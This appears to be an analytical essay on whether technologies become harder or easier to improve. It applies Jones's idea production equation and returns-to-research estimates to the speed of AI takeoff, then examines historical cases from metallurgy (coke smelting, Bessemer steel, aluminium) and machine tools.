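# Do technological improvements get harder or easier? Historical cases and what they imply for AI takeoff

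## What it means for improvements to get harder or easier

Some technologies become harder to improve as they mature, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Others become easier to improve, at least for a while, because each advance supplies better tools or knowledge for the next. Economists care which effect is stronger because that determines whether a steady amount of research can sustain steady growth. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care because AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. *AI takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, could be short if each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, or could take many years if the easy improvements run out first.

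In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

This argument leaves out how hard the next machine is to design. A machine twice as good at designing machines will still take twice as long to design its successor if the task is four times as hard. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise object that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some slow-growing input limits the whole process. If nothing got harder, Good would be right. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026)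 describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings have occurred by the end of the fourth year. Ord adds that real computer chips have needed more and more labour to keep improving. So the dispute is over how much harder each step gets compared with how much more research the previous step makes possible.

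The answer matters a good deal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Ord worries that larger gains with each new model would leave society no chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems. They would also widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival only a few months behind.

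### Slowing down, costing more, feeding back

People who say a technology is "getting harder to improve" may mean several different things, which are easy to confuse.

Improvements getting harder can mean that progress slows, for example from 20% a year to 10%. We can't tell from the slowdown alone how much research went into each year's gain.

Another is *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further proportional improvement takes more research effort than the last. Economists usually measure research effort as the number of researchers or as research spending adjusted for wages. *Research productivity* is a year's proportional improvement divided by that year's research effort, so it falls under diminishing returns.

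The remaining claim is that the technology helps to improve itself, which is a *feedback loop*. This claim is about where the research effort comes from.

Any of these can hold without the others. A field with diminishing returns won't slow down if it keeps hiring fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by economists, describe industries from agriculture to semiconductors as growing steadily by doing ever more research. Progress can also slow without getting harder, for instance when a laboratory loses half its staff. Cunningham and colleagues think that most technologies arguably have feedback loops and that AI has had them for a long time. Pointing out that AI helps to build AI therefore settles very little. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, and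 this requires a strong enough feedback loop.

### The idea production equation

How strong is strong enough? Most recent work on the question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. R is research effort, and the constant δ sets how productive a given amount of research is at the start.

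The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more effort is lost to duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only about 41%, because people working at the same time repeat one another's experiments and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". Tadepalli points out that each idea can be found only once. AI research has already used up some easy ones, such as deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

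The role of β is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

With β at zero, a fixed team of researchers produces the same percentage gain every year, forever. With β above zero, the same team produces a smaller percentage gain each year, and the only way to hold the growth rate up is to enlarge the team. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves, and a fixed team would then produce accelerating progress unaided. (Notation varies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the symbol φ where this equation has 1−β, so that ideas get harder when φ is below 1 and easier when it is above.)

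In this literature, improvements get "harder" when the same team produces a smaller percentage gain each year. If β = 0.5, for example, and the technology becomes twice as good, the same team adds about 1.4 times as much to it each year in absolute terms. But the base is twice as large, so the percentage gain falls to about 0.7 times its old value. The claims that knowledge builds on knowledge and that ideas are getting harder to find can therefore both be correct in this case, even though they seem to disagree.

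### From two exponents to one number

λ and β are hard to estimate separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites one pooled analysis of earlier studies that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. The survey also notes many difficulties in choosing what to count as research and what to count as its output. However, only the ratio of the two exponents matters for the question about takeoff.

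Suppose that A grows at a steady rate and research effort grows at a steady rate too. For the growth rate of A to hold still, the top and bottom of the fraction R^λ / A^β have to rise equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β = r

This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, r. When research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate, so r is the number of times the technology's performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling performance requires four times as much cumulative research at r = 0.5, but only 41% more at r = 2. For the United States economy as a whole, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes a value of about 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity requires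 nearly nine times as much cumulative research.

Growth rates are much easier to estimate than the exponents λ and β. If a technology's efficiency doubles every three years while research effort on it doubles every two, r is about 0.67, whatever the individual values of λ and β. This lets us compare crops, computer chips and AI software on one scale.

However, r depends on what one measures. If A is replaced by its square, every doubling of the old measure counts as two doublings of the new one, so r doubles even though nothing in the world has changed. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of players' strength. The same history of chess programs therefore looks like a straight line in Elo and like exponential growth in the odds of winning. A difference in r between two technologies may partly reflect the choice of measure.

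### When the technology does the research

So far R has been an outside input, a number of people that somebody else decides to hire. Now let the technology supply it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, sets out the extreme case: AI systems do all of the research, and the amount of research they do equals their efficiency A multiplied by a fixed stock of computing power c. Putting R = cA into the equation gives

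growth rate of A = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

On the right-hand side, only A changes, so the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1. Epoch AI uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms, "foom" for r above 1 and "fizzle" for r below 1. Because computing hardware stays fixed, acceleration in this setting is a *software intelligence explosion*.

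When a fixed human team does the research, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Once AI supplies the research, β only has to be smaller than λ, so progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as they do so slowly enough. Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as a sum of two loops, one in which existing technology affects the next discovery directly and one in which better AI contributes more research. The two loops together have to pass the threshold, but neither has to pass it alone.

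The threshold of r = 1 assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A. If doubling A less than doubles research effort, perhaps because part of the work still needs people or experiments that have not become cheaper, the threshold is higher. If research effort grows only as the square root of A, for example, acceleration requires r above 2. The threshold also assumes that A measures how much research work a given stock of computers can do. Epoch AI says some of its own estimates instead track how efficiently a system trains or how little data it needs, and for those the value 1 has no special meaning. These assumptions matter because r for AI may be close to 1, with Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency version at 1.07.

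The speed of progress when AI first automates AI research depends on δ and the amount of research being done, not on r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) suggests that the first AI systems able to automate this research could soon supply far more cognitive work than human researchers do. As a rough estimate, that might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Progress would jump to that pace even if r were low, but would then start to slow.

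### Eth and Davidson's papers

The same analysis includes a toy model that measures all progress in AI by the number of research papers written. A fixed set of computers starts out running one "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), an AI researcher that can do every task in software research and writes one paper a month. Enough papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run two AGIs. Further doublings let them run four, then eight. Each AGI remains as clever and as quick as the first.

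Forethought works through two cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before it in the first case, and one and a half times as many in the second. The last two rows of the table extend the arithmetic.

| Doubling | AGIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
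|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |
| 10th | 512 | 39,366 | 77 | 77 | 0.15 |

If the requirement triples with each doubling of efficiency while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last and progress slows. If the requirement rises by only half, the workforce grows faster than the requirement, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doubling times of 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on form a geometric series that sums to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

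In the bottom row of the accelerating case, the tenth doubling takes about 77 papers, while the first took two. By any ordinary standard research has become far harder, since each paper now produces about a thirty-eighth of the proportional gain it did at the beginning. Yet the tenth doubling takes less than five days. Progress can accelerate even as improvements get steadily harder to find, so evidence that a technology has diminishing returns is not, on its own, evidence against an explosion. We also need to know how steeply the returns diminish.

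Both cases can be expressed as values of r. In the tripling case, if one paper already existed at the start, the running total of papers goes 1, 3, 9, 27. Cumulative work triples with each doubling of efficiency, so r is about 0.63. In the other case, if four papers already existed at the start, the total goes 4, 6, 9, 13.5. Cumulative work grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling, so r is about 1.7.

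The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers are there to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Forethought illustrates the rule with a first doubling that takes one month:

- At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.
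- At r = 1 every doubling takes one month.
- At r = 3 each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before: 19 days, then 12, 7.6 and 4.8. Left to run, the series would finish in under three months.

In a fizzle, progress slows down, but if it starts out fast, AI can still improve a great deal before progress becomes slow. Forethought very roughly compares that thirtyfold year with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time of writing, which also drew on better hardware and higher spending. That thirtyfold year would come when AI could already do the work of AI researchers.

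The rule also leaves out duplicated work. When work is duplicated, λ is below 1 and the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is closer to 1. For example, if r = 3 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, rather than 63%. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually.

### How far to trust the simple picture

Nobody in this debate seems to expect any quantity to become infinite in month eight. Ord takes such a result as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. He suspects it fails because it requires the time each AI system takes to build a better one to shrink towards zero. If training and testing a new system always takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential for a while, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

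Critics also disagree about what the assumption of identical AGIs leaves out. Ord regards a model that adds only more workers as something of a lower bound, since at every point the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli thinks that counting workers overstates what the process can achieve. The standard equation implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students does better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If some research tasks are beyond a given AI system, running more copies of it will not get them done. Both objections seem right, and it isn't clear that they offset each other.

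Forethought also assumes that r stays constant, arguing that researchers find easier ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some proportion. In a field of many independent problems whose difficulty varies enormously, results should then rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Forethought concedes that most of its support for this assumption is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn the analysis.

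Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect r to change. Suppose that an AI system runs two processes that each use half of its compute, and that AI research can improve only one of them. Progress on that one may look explosive for a time, but even if it came to need no compute at all, the whole system would only become twice as efficient. They call this a "growth spurt". A value of r estimated from past data therefore describes one period of a technology's history, and using it to forecast assumes that it will continue to hold.

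### A fast takeoff need not be a discontinuous one

In the toy model, progress comes from ordinary papers that each add a small increment. Every doubling is the same size, and only the time between doublings changes. A rapid takeoff in this model doesn't involve the sudden leap people often picture, where a single insight or training run changes everything. Forethought says its analysis relies only on "business as usual" improvements feeding back into the process that made them, not on jumps in capability.

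A *discontinuity* is a single advance that puts a measure many years ahead of its previous trend. A technology can have one without any feedback loop and then go back to improving slowly. The historical frequency of discontinuities and the historical values of r are therefore evidence about different things. Someone could doubt that AI will ever have a discontinuity and still expect a takeoff that lasts months.

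The two may be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose an observer sees the accelerating toy model only once every three months, much as the public sees a new AI system only when a company releases it. The observer finds one AGI at the start, two at month three and sixteen at month six. The last interval looks like a leap, although the model went through every step in between. Watching more closely would not give much warning either. At month four, halfway to the point where the number of AGIs becomes infinite, there are four AGIs, and the only sign of what is coming is that the second doubling took six weeks, compared with two months for the first.

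## Metallurgy: thresholds that sped up progress, and where it slowed

Progress in metallurgy has been less even than in the toy model of AI research, where every step is equal. For long periods, smiths and ironmasters made small gains by trial and error. Then a furnace got hot enough, or someone worked out what an impurity was doing, and costs fell several-fold within a generation. A *threshold* is a level of temperature, range, precision or knowledge beyond which a method begins to work or progress changes speed. Metallurgy has crossed several thresholds, so it is a good place to look for a technology that became easier to improve as it matured.

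### Getting the fire hot enough

Copper melts at 1,085 °C, which a charcoal fire can reach with air blown into it. Bronze, which is copper with about 10% tin, melts at around 1,000 °C. Smiths needed to know about tin and obtain some to make bronze, but they didn't need a hotter furnace than they used for copper.

Pure iron melts at 1,538 °C, far hotter than an early smelting furnace could get. Early smelters instead burned ore and charcoal together for hours, pulled out a spongy lump, and hammered out the waste, as Jason Crawford describes in The Roots of Progress' *Iron*. This wrought iron was typically softer than bronze. To turn it into steel, smiths had to add a little carbon, for instance by baking the iron in charcoal for weeks, though they didn't know carbon was involved. Indian smiths melted iron with other materials in small crucibles to make a steel now known as wootz, which was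 excellent but never became cheap. Devereaux (2020), in *Collections*, complains that popular writers treat wootz as a lost mystery when the process is fairly well understood.

Carbon also lowers iron's melting point, to about 1,150 °C when it makes up around 4% of the metal. In a tall furnace with a strong blast of air, iron absorbs carbon from the fuel and runs out as a liquid. Chinese ironworkers were probably making this *cast iron* by about 500 BC. Europeans were making it on purpose by the 1400s, after generations of building larger furnaces and driving the bellows with water wheels.

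Crawford finds no clear line between the old European furnace and the new one, which suggests that a gradual change in size and airflow led abruptly to a new product, cast iron. Superconductors are a modern example of a physical threshold, since they lose all electrical resistance only below a critical temperature. Cast iron wasn't an obvious improvement, because it shatters under a hammer, and smelters at first threw it back into the furnace. It became valuable once founders poured it into moulds for bells and cannon.

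Crossing this threshold did not set off continuous progress. In *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation and Technical Change* (2010), the economic historian Joel Mokyr lists iron casting with printing and the three-masted ship among the great inventions of the fifteenth century. He thinks negative feedbacks and hard constraints kept them from starting anything like the Industrial Revolution. The supply of wood was one such constraint on iron production.

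### Iron that helped to make iron

Charcoal for smelting iron comes from woodland, which takes years to grow back, and charcoal crumbles under a heavy load, which limits the height of a furnace. Coal is plentiful in Britain, but the sulphur in it spoils iron. Inventors had been promising to smelt iron with coal since at least 1612. Abraham Darby succeeded at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in 1709, using coke, which is coal baked to drive off its gases and some of its sulphur. Coke is also strong enough to support a tall column of ore. Even so, founders mostly used Darby's iron for cast goods such as pots, and makers of wrought iron largely stayed with charcoal until the 1750s.

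A big coke furnace needs a lot of air, and a water wheel delivers less of it in a dry summer. In the 1740s the Coalbrookdale works used a steam engine to pump water back up to its wheels. In 1776 the ironmaster John Wilkinson used one of James Watt's new engines to blow air directly into a furnace. Wilkinson also bored accurate cylinders for Watt's engines. With a steam-driven blast, an ironworks could stand beside a coal mine instead of a river, and it could run all year.

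Most users still wanted wrought iron, and refining cast iron into it required charcoal. Henry Cort's *puddling* process, of 1784, used coal instead. His furnace kept the burning coal and the iron in separate chambers, so heat reached the metal but impurities in the fuel did not. A worker stirred the iron with a long pole to expose it to the air, which burned off the carbon. Cort's version had problems until ironmasters added a preliminary refining step.

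British furnaces made roughly 30,000 tons of pig iron (cast iron in rough blocks) a year in the mid-eighteenth century, about 68,000 tons in 1788, and about 250,000 tons in 1806.

Better metal also made better tools and engines. Benjamin Huntsman, a clockmaker in Sheffield, wanted more uniform steel. Around 1740 he used coke and an improved furnace to melt steel completely in a crucible, which evened out its carbon and removed more impurities. Mokyr suggests that crucible steel helped bring about other inventions, because machine parts, cutting tools, instruments and springs all needed a hard, durable material, and that historians have overlooked this role.

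Iron went into engines, engines blew air into furnaces, and furnaces made more iron, which formed a feedback loop. But nearly every technology has some such loop, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and this one worked mainly through production and seems to have been a fairly weak source of new ideas. Cheaper iron made the next furnace and the next engine somewhat cheaper, but the cost of iron also included ore, coal, transport and wages. Doubling the supply of iron also didn't double the number of inventors like Cort. In the idea production equation, research effort R was still a number of people, though each had better equipment.

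### Hot air and cheap steel

In the 1820s ironmasters believed that cold air was best for furnaces, because furnaces ran better in winter. They probably did so because winter air is drier. James Neilson, an engineer in Glasgow, tried heating the air before it entered the furnace. Mokyr reports that this "hot blast", which Neilson perfected in 1829, cut blast furnaces' fuel use by two-thirds. Neilson found it mostly by trial and error, but he had also taken chemistry courses, where he learned of Gay-Lussac's work on how gases expand when heated.

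The next obstacle was again a melting point. As carbon burns out of liquid iron, the temperature needed to keep it liquid rises from about 1,150 °C towards 1,538 °C. A puddling furnace couldn't get hot enough, so the iron stiffened into a paste with slag trapped inside, and workers had to gather it into balls by hand.

In 1856, Henry Bessemer announced a process that blew air through molten cast iron from below. Carbon and silicon burning inside the metal released enough heat to keep it liquid without any other fuel. Bessemer's presentation that year promised a temperature "hitherto unattainable in our largest furnaces" (quoted in Suenaga, 2020, *The 'Industrial Enlightenment' and technological paradigms of the modern steel industry*). According to The Roots of Progress, the process cut refining time from days or weeks to less than half an hour.

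Two other methods followed. The Siemens–Martin, or open-hearth, furnace (1865) used its own hot waste gases to preheat the incoming air and fuel. This let it melt steel in a large shallow bath, slowly enough for workers to test the metal as they went. The Gilchrist–Thomas process (1878) let steelmakers use high-phosphorus ores.

Crawford, citing Wikipedia, says the cost of steel fell from £40 to £6–7 per long ton, which is best read as a rough estimate. He also says the price of steel rails in the United States fell from $100 a ton in 1873 to $18 by the 1890s. Part of the fall in rail prices was general deflation, since American consumer prices dropped by roughly a third over the period. Relative to other goods, the price of rails fell nearly fourfold. Steel rails also lasted more than ten times as long as wrought iron ones. American steel production rose from about 20,000 tons in 1867 to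 about 10 million in 1900.

### What the chemists added

The first customers for Bessemer's process often got brittle steel, and for a while nobody could tell them why. Part of the trouble was the carbon content, which was hard to control by stopping the blast of air at the right moment. The metallurgist Robert Mushet solved this by letting the air burn out the carbon, then putting back a measured amount by adding *spiegeleisen*, an alloy of iron, carbon and manganese.

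The rest of the trouble was phosphorus, which makes steel brittle when cold. Bessemer had happened to run his trials on iron that contained little of it, while many of his licensees used ordinary British iron. Puddlers had been removing phosphorus without trying to, because their furnaces were cooler and their slag was rich in iron oxide. *Field-Resolved Three-Phase Dephosphorisation in Molten Steel* (2026) lists the conditions modern steelmakers need to remove phosphorus: plenty of lime, enough iron oxide to supply oxygen, and a lower temperature. Bessemer's hotter process kept the iron liquid but lost two of these conditions. Lime would also have eaten into the acidic, silica-rich lining of his converter.

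Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a clerk in a London police court, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist, a chemist at a Welsh ironworks, instead lined the converter with dolomite, a chemically basic mineral related to limestone. They could then add lime to the melt to carry the phosphorus off in the slag. Adjusting the blast or the shape of the vessel probably would not have led anyone to this solution, because it required knowing which element was causing the problem and what would combine with it.

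Thomas and Gilchrist had a broader *epistemic base* than medieval smiths. This is Mokyr's term for the knowledge of nature on which a technique rests, which at its narrowest is only the fact that the technique works. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy", which could produce important inventions but could not keep improving them.

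Mokyr (2002), in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, argues that inventions with a narrow epistemic base, meaning little knowledge of why they work, adapt badly to new circumstances and stagnate fairly soon. Without that knowledge, an inventor can't tell which features of a process matter and wastes effort on things that cannot succeed. A wider base makes each improvement easier to find. Mokyr compares the base to a fixed factor in production, such as a farmer's single field. While the base stays the same size, additional research yields less and less, and improvement may have a ceiling. Widening the base raises the ceiling, but that also runs into diminishing returns eventually.

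This fits the idea production equation fairly well. Gains shrink as researchers work within a fixed base, which looks like a β above zero. When a discovery widens the base, the productivity constant δ seems to jump, so the same researchers get more done before their gains shrink again from the higher level. On this reading, thresholds can speed up progress many times over even if ideas never get steadily easier to find.

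Mokyr also describes a feedback loop in which scientists tried to explain how existing machines worked, and their explanations helped engineers build better ones. The French engineer Sadi Carnot, for example, studied why some steam engines used less fuel than others. His work led to thermodynamics, which engineers later used to improve engines. Mokyr thinks such loops grew strong enough around the Industrial Revolution to turn occasional invention into continuous progress. This is a much stronger claim than that chemistry helped steelmakers, and the history of steel alone doesn't establish it.

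### How much did the science matter?

Historians disagree about how much science mattered to steel. In 1786, 70 years before Bessemer's process, the French chemists Vandermonde, Berthollet and Monge identified carbon as what distinguishes wrought iron, steel and cast iron. But according to Suenaga, the metallurgist and historian Cyril Smith held that the main innovations in iron and steel "owed almost nothing to the direct influence of science". The economists Mowery and Rosenberg pointed out that Bessemer had no training in chemistry. Smith thought Bessemer got the idea from noticing an unmelted shell on a piece of iron whose surface had oxidised.

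Suenaga sides with Mokyr. Bessemer's 1856 presentation starts from the chemistry of carbon and oxygen, and Crawford (2019), in *Science and steel*, makes the same point. Suenaga explains the long delay by the lack of other technologies, above all furnaces that could reach and withstand the necessary heat. If that is right, the chemical knowledge came first, but cheap steel also required furnaces that could pass a temperature threshold.

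The repairs to Bessemer's process are probably better evidence here than his original insight, since a chance observation and some elementary chemistry could both have contributed to that insight. Mushet's father had published on manganese in steel in 1816, and Thomas worked from a French professor's study of basic firebrick. Even so, the knowledge took a long time to have an effect. Suenaga notes that the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele identified phosphorus as a cause of brittleness in cold iron in 1785, 93 years before the basic lining.

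Part of the reason is that a discovery doesn't reach everyone at once or convince everyone it reaches. In *Observations on the Conversion of Iron into Steel*, published in 1808, the chemist Joseph Priestley still argued that iron becomes steel by absorbing phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire that does not exist. In China, the Hanyang Iron Works began production in 1894, sixteen years after Thomas and Gilchrist's solution, but for its first decade it made poor rails with too much phosphorus. According to *Microstructural Evolution of the Rail Steels Manufactured by Hanyang Iron Works*, the rails improved after the works replaced its Bessemer converters with open-hearth furnaces between 1905 and 1908. The problem was access to knowledge and equipment, since other people had already done the research.

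Understanding did not eliminate trial and error, either. The German chemists who developed the process for making ammonia from air shortly before the First World War knew far more chemistry than Bessemer had, but their search for a good catalyst still took some 20,000 runs on 4,000 substances, by Mokyr's account.

### Aluminium

Aluminium was a threshold that metalworkers couldn't have crossed by improving their furnaces. It binds oxygen so tightly that carbon, which frees iron from its ore, can't free aluminium at any convenient temperature. Before 1886 chemists made it with expensive reagents such as sodium, and it sold for several dollars a pound.

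In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found the same way to extract aluminium cheaply. Aluminium oxide melts above 2,000 °C, but it dissolves in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, at around 1,000 °C. An electric current through the liquid then separates the metal. By the mid-1890s aluminium cost well under a dollar a pound.

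The Hall–Héroult process needs a great deal of electricity, and chemists would have had no affordable source of it a generation earlier, since the first practical generator dates from 1870. This new source of electricity may explain why two people who did not know each other made the same discovery within months. Similarly, the encyclopedia article *Industrial Revolution, Second* lists Bessemer's process among inventions that different people made at practically the same time, and William Kelly in the United States had a comparable method. Duplicates like these suggest that once knowledge and equipment reach a certain level, the next step becomes easy enough for several people to find.

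### Where the gains ran out

Smelters have used the Hall–Héroult process ever since. Good modern plants need about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of aluminium, and the theoretical minimum is about 6, so even a perfect smelter would use roughly half as much electricity as they do.

The same calculation works for iron. Splitting iron oxide into iron and oxygen takes at least as much energy as the two release when they combine. For hematite, the most common ore, that is 824 kilojoules for every 112 grams of iron, or about 7.4 gigajoules per tonne. A modern blast furnace uses about half a tonne of coke and coal per tonne of iron, and that fuel contains around 15 gigajoules. Just before adopting the hot blast, the Clyde ironworks near Glasgow burned around eight tons of coal per ton of iron, or very roughly 215 gigajoules.

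That makes a fourteenfold saving since 1829, or nearly four halvings. Neilson's two-thirds cut accounts for about 1.6 of those halvings and came within a few years. The remaining halvings, a little over two, took most of two centuries. Meanwhile, research on iron and steel grew from a few independent engineers to permanent laboratories such as Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for iron, founded in 1917. The numbers are rough, and the modern one excludes the energy used to prepare the coke and ore. But gains slowed even as the research effort grew much larger, which is the pattern of diminishing returns, and it is clear without an exact count of researchers.

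*The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) examined whether manufacturers could cut the energy used per tonne of five major materials, including steel and aluminium, by 75% by 2050. It considered four technological strategies, regardless of cost. MIT News reported that even the most aggressive scenario reduced energy use by only about 50%.

The steep fall in steel prices also ended. American producers held the price of rails at $28 a ton from 1901 to 1916, so the price in those years is a poor measure of technological progress. The late-1890s price of $18 a ton is roughly $650 to $700 today, adjusted for consumer prices, and ordinary steel has sold for about $500 to $1,000 a ton in recent years. Relative to the other things people buy, steel is therefore about as expensive now as it was in the 1890s. It takes far fewer hours of work to earn the price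 of a ton, but the same is true of most goods. Steelmaking went from improving much faster than the rest of the economy to improving at about the same pace.

Steelmaking kept improving on other measures. Steelmakers developed stainless steel and heat-resistant tool steel in the twentieth century, and they can now control the composition of an alloy to hundredths of a percent. Making a ton of steel in America took about ten hours of labour around 1980 and takes about two today, partly because more plants melt scrap instead of smelting ore. The industry had little room left to improve on energy use and relative price, where the earlier gains had been largest. The slow start, rapid improvement and levelling-off along one measure resemble an S-curve, but one industry isn't enough to assess that pattern.

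### Did metallurgy get easier to improve?

The advances above seem to have come faster over time. Coke smelting, crucible steel, the steam-driven blast, puddling and the hot blast came over about 120 years, or one every 24 years. Bessemer steel, the open hearth, the basic lining and cheap aluminium came within 30 years, or one every seven or eight years, which is about three times the earlier rate.

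However, nobody counted the people who were trying to improve metals before 1900, and there were surely many more of them in 1870 than in 1770. The population of England alone nearly tripled between 1750 and 1850. German and American engineers joined in, universities began to teach chemistry, and railways created a huge market for better rails. If research effort also rose more than threefold, each researcher was producing fewer major advances than before. A list of famous inventions is a poor measure in any case, and it can't show that improvements got easier when a plausible increase in effort would explain all of the acceleration.

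The growth in output is even weaker evidence. Britain's eightfold rise in pig iron between about 1750 and 1806 owed a lot to war, investment and new mines. American steel output grew mainly because the country was building railways and cities. Coke smelting is also a doubtful case. Darby succeeded after about a century of failed attempts, which should count as research effort, and his method took another 40 years to spread.

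A few episodes are still good evidence that the returns to research effort, r, exceeded 1 for a time. If performance triples over some period, r can be below 1 only if cumulative effort more than triples. Neilson's hot blast tripled the iron that a furnace could make from a ton of fuel. For r to have been below 1, people would have had to put more than twice as much work into blast furnaces in those few years as in all the centuries before, which did not happen. Even if cumulative effort had risen by a tenth, which seems generous, r would have been above 10.

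Cheap steel also passes this test, but less clearly. By Crawford's figures, the cost of steel fell about sixfold, so r was above 1 unless cumulative research on steelmaking also rose sixfold. Such a rise is implausible if we count every smith who ever tried to make better steel, but research may have grown by about that much if we count only the trained engineers and chemists who took up the problem after 1856. Hall and Héroult's process passes too, since two young men working separately caused most of the fall in aluminium's price, although they depended on decades of other people's research into electricity.

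These values of r are high partly because they were measured over periods surrounding a breakthrough. Measuring from 1740 to 1850 would make steelmaking look stagnant, and measuring from 1900 to today would show diminishing returns. An average over several centuries combines these phases and depends on the starting date. Metallurgy therefore gives good evidence that research productivity can jump when a field crosses a threshold, but little evidence that improvements kept getting easier after the jump.

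Choosing metallurgy as a case also introduces selection bias. Mokyr warns that historians tend to study the fields where success was possible, such as cotton, steam and iron. Eighteenth-century scientists and physicians made similar efforts in farming and medicine but achieved much less, because the problems were harder. In 1780, it would have been hard to predict that iron would soon become easier to improve and medicine would not.

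The closest published comparison with AI is *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), which covers technologies in general. Korzekwa suggests that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use but then improves very quickly, and he sketches how AI would develop if it followed the same patterns. He says he has not checked rigorously how widely they hold. Bessemer steel fits, since it was brittle at first but became the standard material for rails within about 20 years. Coke-smelted iron doesn't, because most makers of wrought iron had little use for it for four decades after Darby's first success.

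## Tools used to make better tools: machine tools and computers

The feedback loop between iron and steam engines mostly made iron and engines cheaper, and seems to have done much less to make the next invention easier. Machine tools and computers both improved enormously, but neither had a runaway feedback loop, even though they seem like better candidates for one. A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe, and other machine tools can make most of a lathe's parts. Similarly, engineers design new computer chips using software that runs on existing chips.

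### How a lathe can make a better lathe

James Watt's steam engine worked well only if the piston fitted its cylinder closely enough to keep the steam in. Brand's *Precision* describes an early hammered-iron cylinder, six feet wide, that left gaps of up to half an inch around the piston. Existing boring machines held the cutting tool on a bar supported at only one end, which let the tool sag and wander. Around 1775 John Wilkinson built a mill whose bar ran through the cylinder and was supported at both ends, according to History of Information. This reduced the gaps to about a twentieth of an inch. The Science Museum Group, which has a boring bar said to come from that mill, holds that the success of Watt's engine depended entirely on this steam-tight fit. By 1800 England had about 2,000 steam engines, and some powered workshops that made machinery.

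Toolmakers found several ways to keep a machine from passing its own errors on to whatever it made, which might otherwise have left each generation slightly worse than the last.

A lathe spins a workpiece while a tool cuts it. Most eighteenth-century turners held the tool by hand. The London engineer Henry Maudslay clamped it in a slide rest, a carriage that moves along a straight metal guide, so accuracy depended on the guide rather than a steady hand. When a long screw drove the carriage, the lathe could also cut other screws. A toolmaker could correct the errors in the best screw available and use it to cut the screw for the next lathe.

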